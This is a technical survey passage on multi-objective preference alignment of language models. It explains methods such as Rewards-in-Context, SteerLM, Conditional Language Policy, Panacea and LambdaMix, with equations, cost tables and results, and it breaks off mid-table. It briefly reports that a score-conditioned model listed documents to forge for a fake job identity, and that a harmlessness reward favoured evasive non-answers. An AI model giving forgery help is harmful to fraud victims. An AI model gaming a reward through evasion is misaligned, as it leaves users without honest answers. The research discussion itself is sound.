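GenARM, the method that PARM extends, comes second on hypervolume, but its results cluster in some parts of the front and leave gaps in others. Its average weighted reward is the lowest in the table, which suggests that its responses match the requested weights poorly. Lin and colleagues blame the separate training of its reward models, which never learn how the objectives conflict. The same 7-billion-parameter PARM also guided a frozen 65-billion-parameter model, reaching a hypervolume of 121.7, compared with 114.8 for GenARM. Fine-tuning experts of that size would have taken far more compute.

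Leaving aside the training of the reward models that supply scores or margins, the costs compare as follows.

| Approach | Training runs | Models to store | Forward passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | $N$ | $N$ | 1 |
| MODPO | $N$ | $N$ | 1 |
| Rewarded Soups | $M$ | $M$ | 1, after merging |
| Bone Soups | $M$, plus short trial runs | $M$ | 1, after merging |
| Multi-Objective Decoding | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
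| PARM | 1 | 2 (one frozen) | 2 (one per model) |
| Preference-conditioned policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of forward passes is only a rough guide to speed. Lin and colleagues describe PARM as $M$ times faster than GenARM because it runs one reward model instead of $M$. In their timing with three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48, so PARM took about a fifth less time. Both methods also had to run the frozen model, which was several times larger than the reward models.

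*UniARM* (2026) extends the single reward model by training one set of parameters on all the objectives. It uses the preference vector to adjust the features the objectives share, to keep them from interfering with one another. It reports clearly better alignment than earlier methods of this kind, with no extra trainable parameters or generation time, including when a small reward model guides a larger language model.

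## Rewards-in-Context: writing target scores into the prompt

A language model can also take the desired trade-off from its prompt, so only one model has to be stored and run. *Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this with supervised fine-tuning alone, the method used in RLHF's first phase. RiC puts target scores in the prompt, such as 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and trains the model to produce a response that earns those scores. Users still state a preference vector, and a fixed formula converts its weights into target scores.

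### Learning from scored responses

Training starts from an existing dataset of prompts and responses. The reward models score every response, and RiC rescales each objective's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A score of 2.0 then means two standard deviations above the average response. RiC rounds the scores to one decimal place and writes them after the prompt, each behind a marker that identifies its objective. The model learns to predict the response from the prompt and the scores together, by minimising

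$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta\big(y \mid x,\, r_1(x,y), \dots, r_M(x,y)\big)\big]$$

For the wasp question, the dataset might contain the same prompt four times. If we ignore the rescaling, the scores (1.0, 0.1) would come before answer A with its full instructions, (0.7, 0.7) before B, and so on. RiC filters nothing at this stage, because even bad responses are useful as examples of low scores. The dominated answer C therefore stays in the data as an example of a response that scores (0.5, 0.6).

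Most responses in a real dataset have middling scores, and few lie near the Pareto front, where users want the model to be. In a second stage, the model therefore generates new data. RiC picks random training prompts and sets the target to the maximum for every objective but one, which gets a random value. The model writes 20,000 responses to these prompts, and the reward models score them. A filter then discards every response that fails to beat a threshold on at least one objective. Each threshold is the objective's 0.7-quantile, the score that 70% of responses do not exceed. The model trains for another 4,000 steps on the remaining responses, mixed with filtered responses from the original dataset. In this round, the prompt contains the scores each response earned, not the targets used to generate it.

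The filter is fairly loose. With two independent objectives, about half of all responses would pass, since a high score on either one is enough. The filter can also remove good responses. If the thresholds came from the four wasp answers alone, they would be about 0.73 on both objectives. A and D would pass, but B and C would fail, even though B is the best answer at equal weights.

### From weights to target scores

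When a user supplies a preference vector, RiC has to turn each weight $w_i$ into a target score $R_i$. The simplest way is to spread the weights linearly over the range of the reward:

$$R_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,\big(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\big)$$

The linear formula that converts weights into target scores needs a lowest and a highest score for every objective. Extreme values in the dataset could distort this range, so Yang and colleagues instead use the smallest and largest of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, usually around −4 and 4. For a user who cares equally about two objectives, the formula then gives targets of (0, 0), so the prompt requests an average response on both.

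To get better targets, Yang and colleagues treat the choice as a small optimisation problem. Let $z_i$ be the position of a reward within its range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The targets should maximise the weighted sum of the $z_i$, subject to a limit on how high all of them can be at once:

$$\max_{\mathbf{z}} \sum_i w_i z_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big(\sum_i z_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \leq 1$$

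For $p = 2$ and two objectives, the limit is a quarter circle, and the solution is the preference vector divided by its length, $z_i = w_i / \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. As $p$ grows, the quarter circle bulges outwards until it becomes a square, where both scores can reach their maximum together. The solution is then (4, 4) for every user, which gives no control at all. Yang and colleagues repair this by hand. An objective with at least an equal share of the weight keeps its maximum target, and the target for any other objective falls in proportion to its weight:

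$$R_i = \begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i \geq 1/M \\ r_i^{\min} + M w_i\,\big(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min}\big) & \text{if } w_i < 1/M \end{cases}$$

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), for example, the first objective gets a target of 4 and the second gets −4 + 2 × 0.3 × 8 = 0.8. The table compares the three mappings for a range of −4 to 4.

| Preference vector | Linear | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$, adjusted |
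|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1.7, 1.7) | (4, 4) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1.6, −1.6) | (3.4, −0.8) | (4, 0.8) |
| (1, 0) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |

The main experiments use the mapping in the last column. The mapping for $p = 2$ gave very similar results, and both did better than the linear one. However, the limits used in the optimisation problem, the quarter circle and the square, are assumptions and don't come from measuring which combinations of scores the model can reach.

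### Can the model improve on its data?

PPO makes high-scoring responses more likely. RiC's loss does not favor high scores, because the scores are only part of the input. The model learns to reproduce any response, terrible or excellent, when the prompt contains that response's scores. He and colleagues therefore list RiC as a method without explicit policy improvement. This raises the objection that a model that only imitates its data should not be able to do better than its data.

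Similar methods existed for control tasks such as simulated robotics, and *RvS* (2021) brought many of them into a common framework. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such training converges to with unlimited data. If a whole response counts as one action, their result reads

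$$\pi(y \mid x, \mathbf{R}) = \pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{P(\mathbf{R} \mid x, y)}{P(\mathbf{R} \mid x)}$$

The trained policy is the policy that produced the data, re-weighted by Bayes' rule towards responses that earned the requested scores. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula for a vector of returns. A reward model always gives the same scores to the same prompt and response, so $P(\mathbf{R} \mid x, y)$ is 1 if the response has exactly the requested scores and 0 otherwise.

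If the four wasp answers are equally common in the data, a request for (0.7, 0.7) therefore produces B every time. The KL-penalised optimum at equal weights, with $\beta$ at 0.2, gave B only 41% of the time. So with the right scores in the prompt, supervised conditioning can do much better than the average of its data, and can choose a good response more consistently than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But a request for (1.0, 1.0) matches none of the four answers. The formula is then undefined, because its numerator and denominator are both zero, and the output depends on how the network generalises from other combinations.

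Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy if the environment is deterministic and the data contain that return for every starting state. Text generation meets the first condition, since adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The second is harder to meet, because the data must include a response with the requested scores for every prompt. With limited data, their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the probability of the requested return, so the guarantee is weak for returns that are rare in the data. They also show that, unlike methods based on dynamic programming, conditioning generally cannot combine the good parts of several mediocre attempts.

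RiC's mapping often produces rare combinations of target scores. At equal weights, the targets are (4, 4), four standard deviations above average on both objectives. If the two scores were independent and normally distributed, about one response in a billion would score that high on both, while the dialogue dataset has about 160,000 prompts. Helpfulness and harmlessness tend to conflict, so such responses are probably even rarer. RiC therefore has to extrapolate for users who want an even balance.

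Extrapolation seems to work reasonably well for conflicting objectives, judging by the fronts in the experiments, but it worked badly for positively correlated rewards. Yang and colleagues tried two reward models trained on very similar data, whose scores had a correlation of 0.60, and then the length and reading difficulty of summaries, with a correlation of 0.35. RiC produced no clear front in either case. They attribute this to the model learning the correlation and concentrating on only one reward. A lack of relevant training examples may also have contributed, because the mapping sets the target scores to (4, −4) when all the weight is on one objective, and positively correlated rewards almost never give such opposite scores.

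The second training stage partly answers the objection because it changes the data. If some of the new responses are better than the old ones, the next round of fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce them on request. Repeating the process can move the front outwards even though every round is supervised. Yang and colleagues found that training on the original dataset alone already gave a considerable front, and that new responses improved it further. Most of this improvement remained when they switched off rejection sampling, so it came mainly from training on fresh responses to ambitious targets. The experiments used at most two rounds of new data, so they do not show how much more rounds could improve the model.

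### The original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested RiC on two text tasks with Llama-2 7B. The first used Anthropic's dialogue dataset and reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The second used 14,900 Reddit posts with summaries, two reward models for general human preference and one for faithfulness to the post. For each task they averaged the scores over 2,000 test prompts and compared the resulting fronts on a plot. RiC's front lay outside those of MORLHF and Rewarded Soups on all four pairs of objectives. RiC also beat MODPO on the two pairs where they tested MODPO.

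RiC's advantage was clearest on summaries, but part of it may come from the model it started from. The original Llama-2 model scored well on faithfulness, and ordinary fine-tuning on preferred summaries lowered that score. MORLHF and Rewarded Soups started from the fine-tuned model and struggled to recover the lost faithfulness, whereas RiC started from the original. Yang and colleagues credit RiC with preserving the original model's strengths, but this can't be separated from the effect of skipping fine-tuning in their experiment. The same reward models also labelled the training data and scored the results.

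RiC needs much less compute than MORLHF or Rewarded Soups. With two objectives and five preference vectors, MORLHF took 1,477 GPU hours and Rewarded Soups took 623. The full RiC method, with two rounds of new data, took 153 hours, about a tenth as many as MORLHF. Without the new data, RiC took 54. The savings over MORLHF depend on the number of preference vectors, because MORLHF needs a separate run for each. One run took about 295 hours, so a developer who needed only a single trade-off would save about half the compute by using the full RiC method.

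RiC also worked with all three dialogue objectives at once, where its front was better than that of Rewarded Soups. Models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters all followed the preference vector, and larger ones generally scored higher. The same approach let users trade beauty against file size in the image generator Stable Diffusion, without new data from a second stage.

Some of the example responses show that a high score does not always mean a good response. One user asked for help using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the documents to forge. At equal weights, it gave ordinary advice about job applications and proof of identity. With all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it did not understand the question. Yang and colleagues note that such replies were common at this setting, so the harmlessness reward apparently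 scores evasion higher than a clear refusal. They also warn that malicious users could request harmful scores, a problem for every method of this kind, and recommend extra checks and filters.

### Other models that follow scores, levels or directions

SteerLM appeared a few months before RiC and also conditions a model on labels. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), a prediction model first learns to rate responses on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, for instance from 0 to 4. It then labels a larger dataset, and the language model learns to produce each response from its prompt and labels. Unlike RiC, SteerLM uses a few fixed levels and does not aim for the Pareto front. When it generates new data, it reuses the scores from existing examples instead of setting more ambitious ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that nothing in the original training checks whether new responses have the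 requested attributes. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses and trains the model towards the distribution that the attribute ratings imply. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a modified version of SteerLM drifted so far from the starting model that its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, became very large. Models conditioned on attribute labels are still common baselines, and *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example, compares against a SteerLM-style model.

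*Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adds a stage of learning from comparisons. Users request levels in the prompt, such as 5 for helpfulness, and can leave some objectives open. After supervised fine-tuning on labelled responses, the model is trained with DPO on pairs ranked by a weighted sum of values $g_i$. For an objective with a requested level $c_i$ and an actual rating $p_i$, the value is $-\lambda_i |p_i - c_i|$, where $\lambda_i$ sets the strength of the penalty. For an open objective, it is $p_i$. If a user requests level 3, a response rated 3 therefore beats one rated 5 on that objective. With Mistral-7B as the base model and GPT-4 as the judge, the method averaged 7.69 out of 10 across helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 6.38 for ordinary DPO. But this average uses the best setting for each test. The setting for maximum helpfulness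 scored only 3.37 on harmlessness, and the one for maximum harmlessness scored 4.09 on helpfulness. The best single setting averaged 6.71, the same as Curry-DPO, a DPO variant without these controls.

Requested scores can also be impossible for a particular prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Its method, Directional Preference Alignment, instead puts a direction into the prompt, which is a list of weights whose squares add up to one, such as (0.8, −0.6) for a helpful but concise answer. Some response always scores highest in a given direction, so the request is always feasible. For each prompt and direction, the model writes 16 responses and trains on the one with the highest weighted sum. In the wasp example, 16 draws from four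 equally likely answers would include B 99% of the time, so almost every training example for equal weights would be B. The loss is still supervised, but selecting the best response makes the training a form of policy improvement. Wang and colleagues ran four rounds with Mistral-7B, and each round's front dominated the previous one. From the first round on, the fronts also dominated SteerLM and a DPO model according to the reward model used for training. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO.

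Language models sometimes misread numbers, for example by treating 9.11 as larger than 9.8. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the scores in the prompt with the index of a utility function, which turns a reward vector into one number. The method trains about ten small networks as utility functions, each increasing in every reward, and makes them as different from one another as possible. Because these functions are non-linear, some may favour points on the front that maximise no weighted sum. Each training response gets the index of the function on which it ranks highest relative to the rest of the data. At inference, RiC's linear mapping turns the preference vector into target scores, and the prompt gets the index of the function that gives those targets the highest value. Ten functions allow at most ten settings, so nearby preference vectors often lead to the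 same behaviour. Cheng and colleagues report better fronts than RiC and Rewarded Soups with Llama-2 7B. Five functions gave a slightly narrower front than ten, while fifteen brought no clear gain. Linear functions did somewhat worse but still gave strong results, so non-linearity accounts for only part of the advantage. Training took 11.3 GPU hours on the dialogue task, compared with 20.3 for RiC. A shorter prompt seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, since both methods fine-tune one model on scored responses.

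## Conditional Language Policy and Panacea: the preference vector in the parameters

A model that reads weights or target scores from its prompt has to learn how text such as "80% harmless" should change its answers. Two methods instead compute part of the model's parameters from the preference vector. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi et al., 2024) mixes several copies of the same parameters. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma et al., 2024) adds one small set of parameters to the model and scales a few of them by the weights. Both methods train on random preference vectors, so a single training run covers the whole simplex.

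### Copies trained as a mixture

Conditional Language Policy (CLP) splits the model's parameters into two parts. All preference vectors share the first part, while the second part has one copy per objective. The copies start identical to the reference model. For a given preference vector, the model uses a weighted average of the copies, as in Rewarded Soups. But Rewarded Soups averages its experts only after training each one alone, while CLP averages the copies at every training step. The averaged model for that step's preference vector writes the response. The update then changes the shared part and all the copies, using the usual weighted sum of rewards and KL penalty. Once the copies are averaged, writing a response takes no more computation than with an ordinary model.

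It isn't obvious why the first copy should end up specialising in helpfulness, since every copy trains on every reward. The reason is that the same weights appear twice, once in the mixture and once in the reward. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the directions in which the parameters should move to improve helpfulness and harmlessness, and suppose for simplicity that they stay constant. An update at $\mathbf{w}$ moves the model along $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$, and the first copy receives a share $w_1$ of it. Averaged over a uniform preference distribution, the first copy therefore moves along

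$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_1 (w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}\, g_1 + \tfrac{1}{6}\, g_2$$

The first copy learns twice as much from helpfulness as from harmlessness, and the second copy does the opposite. In Rewarded Soups, each expert learns only from its own objective. How much the copies specialise in CLP depends on the preference distribution. For a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$, the ratio of what a copy learns from its main objective to what it learns from the other is $(\alpha+1)/\alpha$, which is 3 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only 1.2 when $\alpha$ is 5. Training mostly near the centre of the simplex therefore makes the copies more alike, so changing the preference vector has less effect on the model.

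CLP can also make the strength of the KL penalty adjustable after training. Its objective gives the reward a weight of $1-\kappa$ and the KL penalty a weight of $\kappa$, and training draws $\kappa$ at random along with the preference vector. A function of $\kappa$ sets a coefficient $\gamma$, which pulls the mixture towards the reference model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{cond}}(\kappa, \mathbf{w}) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \theta_{\mathrm{cond}}^{(m)} + \gamma\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

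Here $\theta_{\mathrm{cond}}^{(m)}$ is the copy for objective $m$, and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ holds the reference model's values for the same parameters. A developer who finds that the model has drifted too far from the reference model can then get a version closer to it without retraining.

The memory CLP needs depends on which parameters have copies. The table shows the memory needed for a model with the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, which has about 6.7 billion parameters.

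| Parameters with one copy per objective | Added by each objective after the first | Total for two objectives | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (full CLP) | 6.7 billion | 13.5 billion | 33.7 billion |
| Attention layers | 2.1 billion | 8.9 billion | 15.3 billion |
| Output layer | 0.13 billion | 6.9 billion | 7.3 billion |
| None (weights in the prompt only) | 0 | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |

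Full CLP stores as much as Rewarded Soups. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes conditioning in the attention layers as parameter-efficient and steerable, and adapts such mechanisms to build a model with adjustable sensitivity to risk. Mixing output layers is the same as mixing logits, the raw scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. This multiplies the probabilities much as Multi-Objective Decoding does, but the earlier layers run only once. The last variant keeps the training procedure and puts the preference weights in the prompt. CLP can also combine mixed parameters with preference weights in the prompt.

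### Why the mixtures need training

Wang and colleagues prove that combining separately trained experts can come close to the Pareto front if the best policies for the individual rewards are aligned, but can fail otherwise. They construct a case in which every untrained mixture fails and CLP succeeds. They also prove that mixing logits is near-optimal under a coverage condition.

The wasp example can illustrate this kind of failure. Suppose each expert has learned to give one answer a logit of 20 and every other answer a logit of 0. The helpfulness expert almost always gives A, the full instructions, and the harmlessness expert almost always gives D, the advice to call a professional. Each expert is as good as it can be at its own objective.

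| Logits | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness expert, trained alone | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmlessness expert, trained alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First copy, trained as part of a mixture | 20 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second copy, trained as part of a mixture | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 20 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 10 | 13.3 | 0 | 10 |

The equal mixture of the experts gives A or D almost every time, for a weighted sum of 0.55, even though B scores 0.70. No other weighting of the two experts helps, because neither has learned that B is better than C.

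The logits in the lower half of the table solve the problem. At equal weights, the mixture gives B 93% of the time. Its most likely answer becomes A when helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight and D when it has less than one third, which are exactly the right thresholds. Each copy on its own still gives its top answer more than 99% of the time. Training on mixtures rewards learning the logit of 13.3, whereas training an expert alone does not, because B is never the best answer when only one objective counts.

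The failure depends on the experts having lost information about how good the compromise answers are. Experts that exactly solve the KL-penalised problem retain this information, which is why Multi-Objective Decoding can be exact. A weak penalty or imperfect training can erase some of it.

### CLP on summaries

Wang and colleagues tested CLP on two summarisation datasets. One comparison used a natural language inference (NLI) reward, which checks whether the source text supports the summary, and ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Full CLP and the prompt-only variant both produced fronts that dominated Rewarded Soups' front, and full CLP's front was clearly wider than the prompt-only variant's. Training on mixtures therefore improved the summaries whether the preference weights entered through the prompt alone or also through the parameters, but conditioning the parameters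 gave more control.

The same pattern held across several reward functions and model sizes. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model used as an automatic judge, also rated CLP's summaries as better and easier to steer than those of the existing methods. CLP's steerability was similar to or better than that of Rewarded Soups, so its main advantage over that method was quality at intermediate weights, which are not used to train the soup's experts.

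Prompt-only conditioning can also be sensitive to how the prompt expresses the weights. Lee and colleagues cite the CLP experiments, in which the prompt-only variant depended particularly strongly on the preference distribution and became more steerable as that distribution narrowed. A developer may therefore need several trial runs to find a distribution that works, which would offset some of the savings from having no extra parameters.

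### Panacea: weights as singular values

Zhong and colleagues start from a problem with ordinary preference labels. Suppose two people each label half of a dataset. One gives helpfulness 90% of the weight and the other gives it 10%, so for the wasp question the first prefers A and the second prefers D. If training maximises the average of their rewards, it uses the average of their preference vectors, (0.5, 0.5), and the model learns to give B, which neither person would have picked. Zhong and colleagues therefore collect separate labels for each objective and don't fix the weights until someone uses the model.

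Panacea puts the weights into a variant of LoRA based on the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row, and multiplies each by a number that sets its strength, the singular value. An SVD-LoRA layer leaves the original weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_0$ frozen and adds such a sum to it:

$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{W}_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\, \mathbf{u}_i \mathbf{v}_i^\top + \sum_{m=1}^{M} s\, w_m\, \mathbf{u}_{k+m} \mathbf{v}_{k+m}^\top$$

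The first sum has $k$ ordinary learned singular values $\sigma_i$ and is the same for every user. In the second sum, each objective has one term, whose strength is the user's weight $w_m$ times a learned scaling factor $s$. Training also penalises overlap between the columns and between the rows, which keeps the terms distinct. If $s$ is 0.5 in a layer, a preference vector of (0.8, 0.2) gives the two objectives strengths of 0.4 and 0.1.

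Panacea needs very few trainable parameters. A square weight matrix of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With two objectives and $k = 8$, the value used in all the experiments, Panacea adds ten columns and ten rows of 4,096 numbers each, eight singular values and one scaling factor. The total is 81,929 trainable parameters, or about 0.5% of the original matrix. Each further objective adds 8,192 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in full CLP.

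As evidence that a single term per objective in each matrix can change a large model enough, Zhong and colleagues cite preliminary tests in which SVD-LoRA with only four terms matched full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The scaling factor proved essential. The learned singular values ranged from about 0.01 down to 0.00001 and differed between matrices, so unscaled preference weights such as 0.8 would have swamped them. Fixing the factor in advance, at values from 1 to 0.00001, gave a much worse front in every case than learning it separately for each matrix.

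Panacea and CLP are closer than they look. Because the weights add up to one, the formula above can also read

$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \Big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{shared}} + s\, \mathbf{u}_{k+m} \mathbf{v}_{k+m}^\top\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{shared}}$ stands for the frozen matrix plus the first sum. This is a weighted average of one matrix per objective, just as in CLP, except that the matrices differ from each other in only one term.

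### The training loop and its two objectives

Each Panacea training step draws a preference vector, inserts it into every layer, and computes the resulting model's objective value for each goal. It then uses the preference vector to combine these values into a single number, and takes a gradient step to update the columns, rows, singular values and scaling factors. The singular values and scaling factors start at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before training. Training draws the corners of the simplex, which put all the weight on one goal, more often than other points, to push each objective's term towards its own goal.

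The values $J_m$ can come from RLHF, DPO or supervised fine-tuning. The default way to combine them is the weighted sum. The alternative is Tchebycheff aggregation, which looks only at the objective that falls furthest short:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{m}\; w_m \big(J_m(\pi_{\theta}) - z_m\big)$$

Here $z_m$ is an ideal value that no policy exceeds on objective $m$. In the wasp example the ideal is 1 for both objectives. At equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.45 for A and D, 0.25 for C and 0.15 for B, so B wins, as it does under the weighted sum. But A overtakes B when helpfulness has three quarters of the weight, compared with two thirds under the weighted sum. The same preference vector can therefore lead to different answers under the two rules.

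Tchebycheff aggregation can also reach unsupported points. If a single answer E that scores (0.5, 0.5) replaces B and C, E is on the front because neither A nor D dominates it. Linear scalarization never selects E, because its weighted sum is always 0.5 and the better of A and D always scores at least 0.55. Tchebycheff aggregation selects E at equal weights, because its shortfall is 0.25, compared with 0.45 for A and D.

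Unlike a single response, a policy can give A half the time and D the other half. Its average rewards are then (0.55, 0.55), better than those of E on both objectives. The formula above uses average rewards, so the alternating policy has a shortfall of 0.225 and beats E. Panacea's version for RLHF instead finds the largest shortfall of each response and then takes the average, which gives 0.45 for the alternating policy and 0.25 for E, so E wins again. A user who asks for balance would probably prefer one balanced answer to a coin toss between two extremes, so the second version seems more useful, but it is a different objective from the formula above.

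Zhong and colleagues find Tchebycheff aggregation less suitable for RLHF in practice because the highest possible reward is hard to know. They tested it with DPO, where the ideal value is zero. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was slightly smaller than the weighted sum's with both base models (0.317 against 0.322, and 0.334 against 0.337).

### The recovery theorem

Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, for almost every preference vector, if training maximises the average aggregated objective over the simplex. The theorem covers both ways of combining the objectives and makes two assumptions:

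1. For every preference vector, the model can reach the maximum of the aggregated objective.
2. For any given preference vector, the possible policies include every probability distribution over responses.

The proof for the weighted sum uses the alternating policy from the previous example. Picking at random between two available policies gives another available policy, whose average rewards lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of achievable average rewards therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which makes it convex, and every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. A trained model that maximises the average objective can be suboptimal only on a region of the simplex with zero probability, because improving it on a region with positive probability would raise the average.

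The paper calls both assumptions easy to satisfy, which is optimistic. The first assumes most of the conclusion, namely that one set of parameters can serve all preference vectors perfectly. Panacea has only one term per objective in each matrix to achieve this, and the term's strength can only grow in proportion to the objective's weight. The second assumption fails for a fixed model with small adapters because such a model cannot represent every distribution over texts. Gradient descent on a finite dataset also isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum.

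The proof also treats the objective of a randomised policy as the exact average of the two original objectives. This is correct for rewards. With the KL penalty, the value can be higher than the average but not lower, so the argument still holds. For DPO, the value can be lower than the average because the loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities, so this step needs a separate argument.

Even a perfect model might not cover the "entire" front. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for the original wasp answers is to give A, B or D, depending on the weights. A policy that alternates between A and B is also on the front, but it maximises the weighted sum only when helpfulness has exactly two thirds of the weight, and there it ties with A and B. A model can therefore be optimal for every preference vector and produce only three different results. No user would lose weighted reward, but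 the available trade-offs would jump instead of changing gradually.

The proof does not depend on singular values, so it would apply equally to a prompt-conditioned model that met the same assumptions. The theorem therefore supports training on the whole simplex, but it gives no reason to put the preference vector in the parameters rather than the prompt.

### From two objectives to ten

In their first experiments, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from base models with only basic instruction tuning, because finished chat models were hard to steer towards answering risky questions. They added conciseness as a third objective, with a reward that stays at its maximum up to 50 tokens and then falls steadily with length. For experiments with three to ten objectives, they used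 Llama-3-8B-Instruct and styles such as humorous, philosophical, formal and sycophantic. The table gives hypervolumes, which are comparable only within a row.

| Objectives | Base model | Training | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | Llama-1 | RLHF | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama-2 | RLHF | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful, harmless | Llama-1 | DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
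| Helpful, harmless | Llama-2 | DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama-2 | RLHF | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Helpful, harmless, concise | Llama-2 | DPO | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three styles | Llama-3 | Supervised | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Four styles | Llama-3 | Supervised | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Five styles | Llama-3 | Supervised | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Ten styles | Llama-3 | Supervised | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea had the larger hypervolume in every row. The RLHF results are the most convincing, because reward models scored actual responses and the gaps are large. With three objectives, most of Rewarded Soups' results crowded into one corner, while Panacea's spread evenly over the front. The DPO gaps are much smaller, and the DPO results measure how often the model correctly ranks the two responses in a labelled pair, not the quality of the text it writes.

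Panacea even beat eleven MORLHF models in the Llama-1 test. In theory it can't do better than a perfectly trained specialist at any preference vector, so the eleven specialists must have fallen short of their optimum. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on the objectives together helps the model learn each one. Snapshots from the training run fit this explanation, since the model first learned to be harmless and then became more helpful.

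The twelvefold gap in the experiment with ten styles is less impressive than it looks, because hypervolume multiplies one length per objective and small advantages compound. A factor of twelve over ten objectives is an advantage of roughly 28% per objective, compared with 20% for three styles and 33% for five. The advantage per objective therefore doesn't keep growing with the number of objectives.

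There is a deeper problem with the supervised experiments. Llama-3 wrote the training data by answering the same instructions in each style, and the test score was the model's loss on held-out texts of each style. If $p_m$ is the distribution of texts in style $m$, the weighted objective is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_m}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy that maximises this is $\pi = \sum_m w_m p_m$, which picks style $m$ with probability $w_m$ and writes in it. With equal weights on humour and philosophy, the best possible model is humorous half the time and philosophical the other half, so it can score well without combining the two in a single answer. These experiments therefore show that one small set of parameters can hold ten styles and control how often each appears. They don't show whether it can blend them, and using reward models on all ten objectives would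 be a better test of that.

In a smaller test, conditioning only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers or only the first ten layers worked about as well as conditioning all of them. Conditioning only the last ten did worse, so the preference vector seems to need to act early in the network. In another test, the experimenters multiplied the preference vectors by eight, far outside anything seen in training, and Panacea still wrote sensible responses that matched the requested preference. Rewarded Soups produced unreadable text when they doubled its weights, which scales its merged update by the same factor of eight.

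### What the parameters buy over a line of text

Panacea's original experiments did not compare it with a prompt-conditioned model trained the same way. Karouzos and Aletras (2026) made this comparison with newer models in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. They trained Panacea, the prompt-only variant of CLP, and their own method, LambdaMix, with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO is an alternative to PPO that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the rest of the group.

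LambdaMix gives each objective a complete LoRA adapter and adds up the adapters in proportion to the weights:

$$\mathbf{W}(\mathbf{w}) = \mathbf{W}_0 + c \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \mathbf{B}_m \mathbf{A}_m$$

The constant $c$ sets the size of the update, and $\mathbf{B}_m$ and $\mathbf{A}_m$ are the two thin matrices of adapter $m$. The adapters are larger than Panacea's single term per objective but smaller than CLP's full copies. As in CLP, the same preference vector mixes the adapters and weights the rewards. Training starts at equal weights and gradually widens the range of preference vectors. LambdaMix also standardises each reward within its group before applying the weights, so that a reward with a larger scale doesn't dominate the sum.

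The table shows helpfulness and harmlessness results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model, at eleven preference vectors. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average reward. The three rows below LambdaMix show results from training with the mixture, the reward weights or both fixed at (0.5, 0.5).

| Policy | Hypervolume | Range in helpfulness | Range in harmlessness |
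|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.814 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
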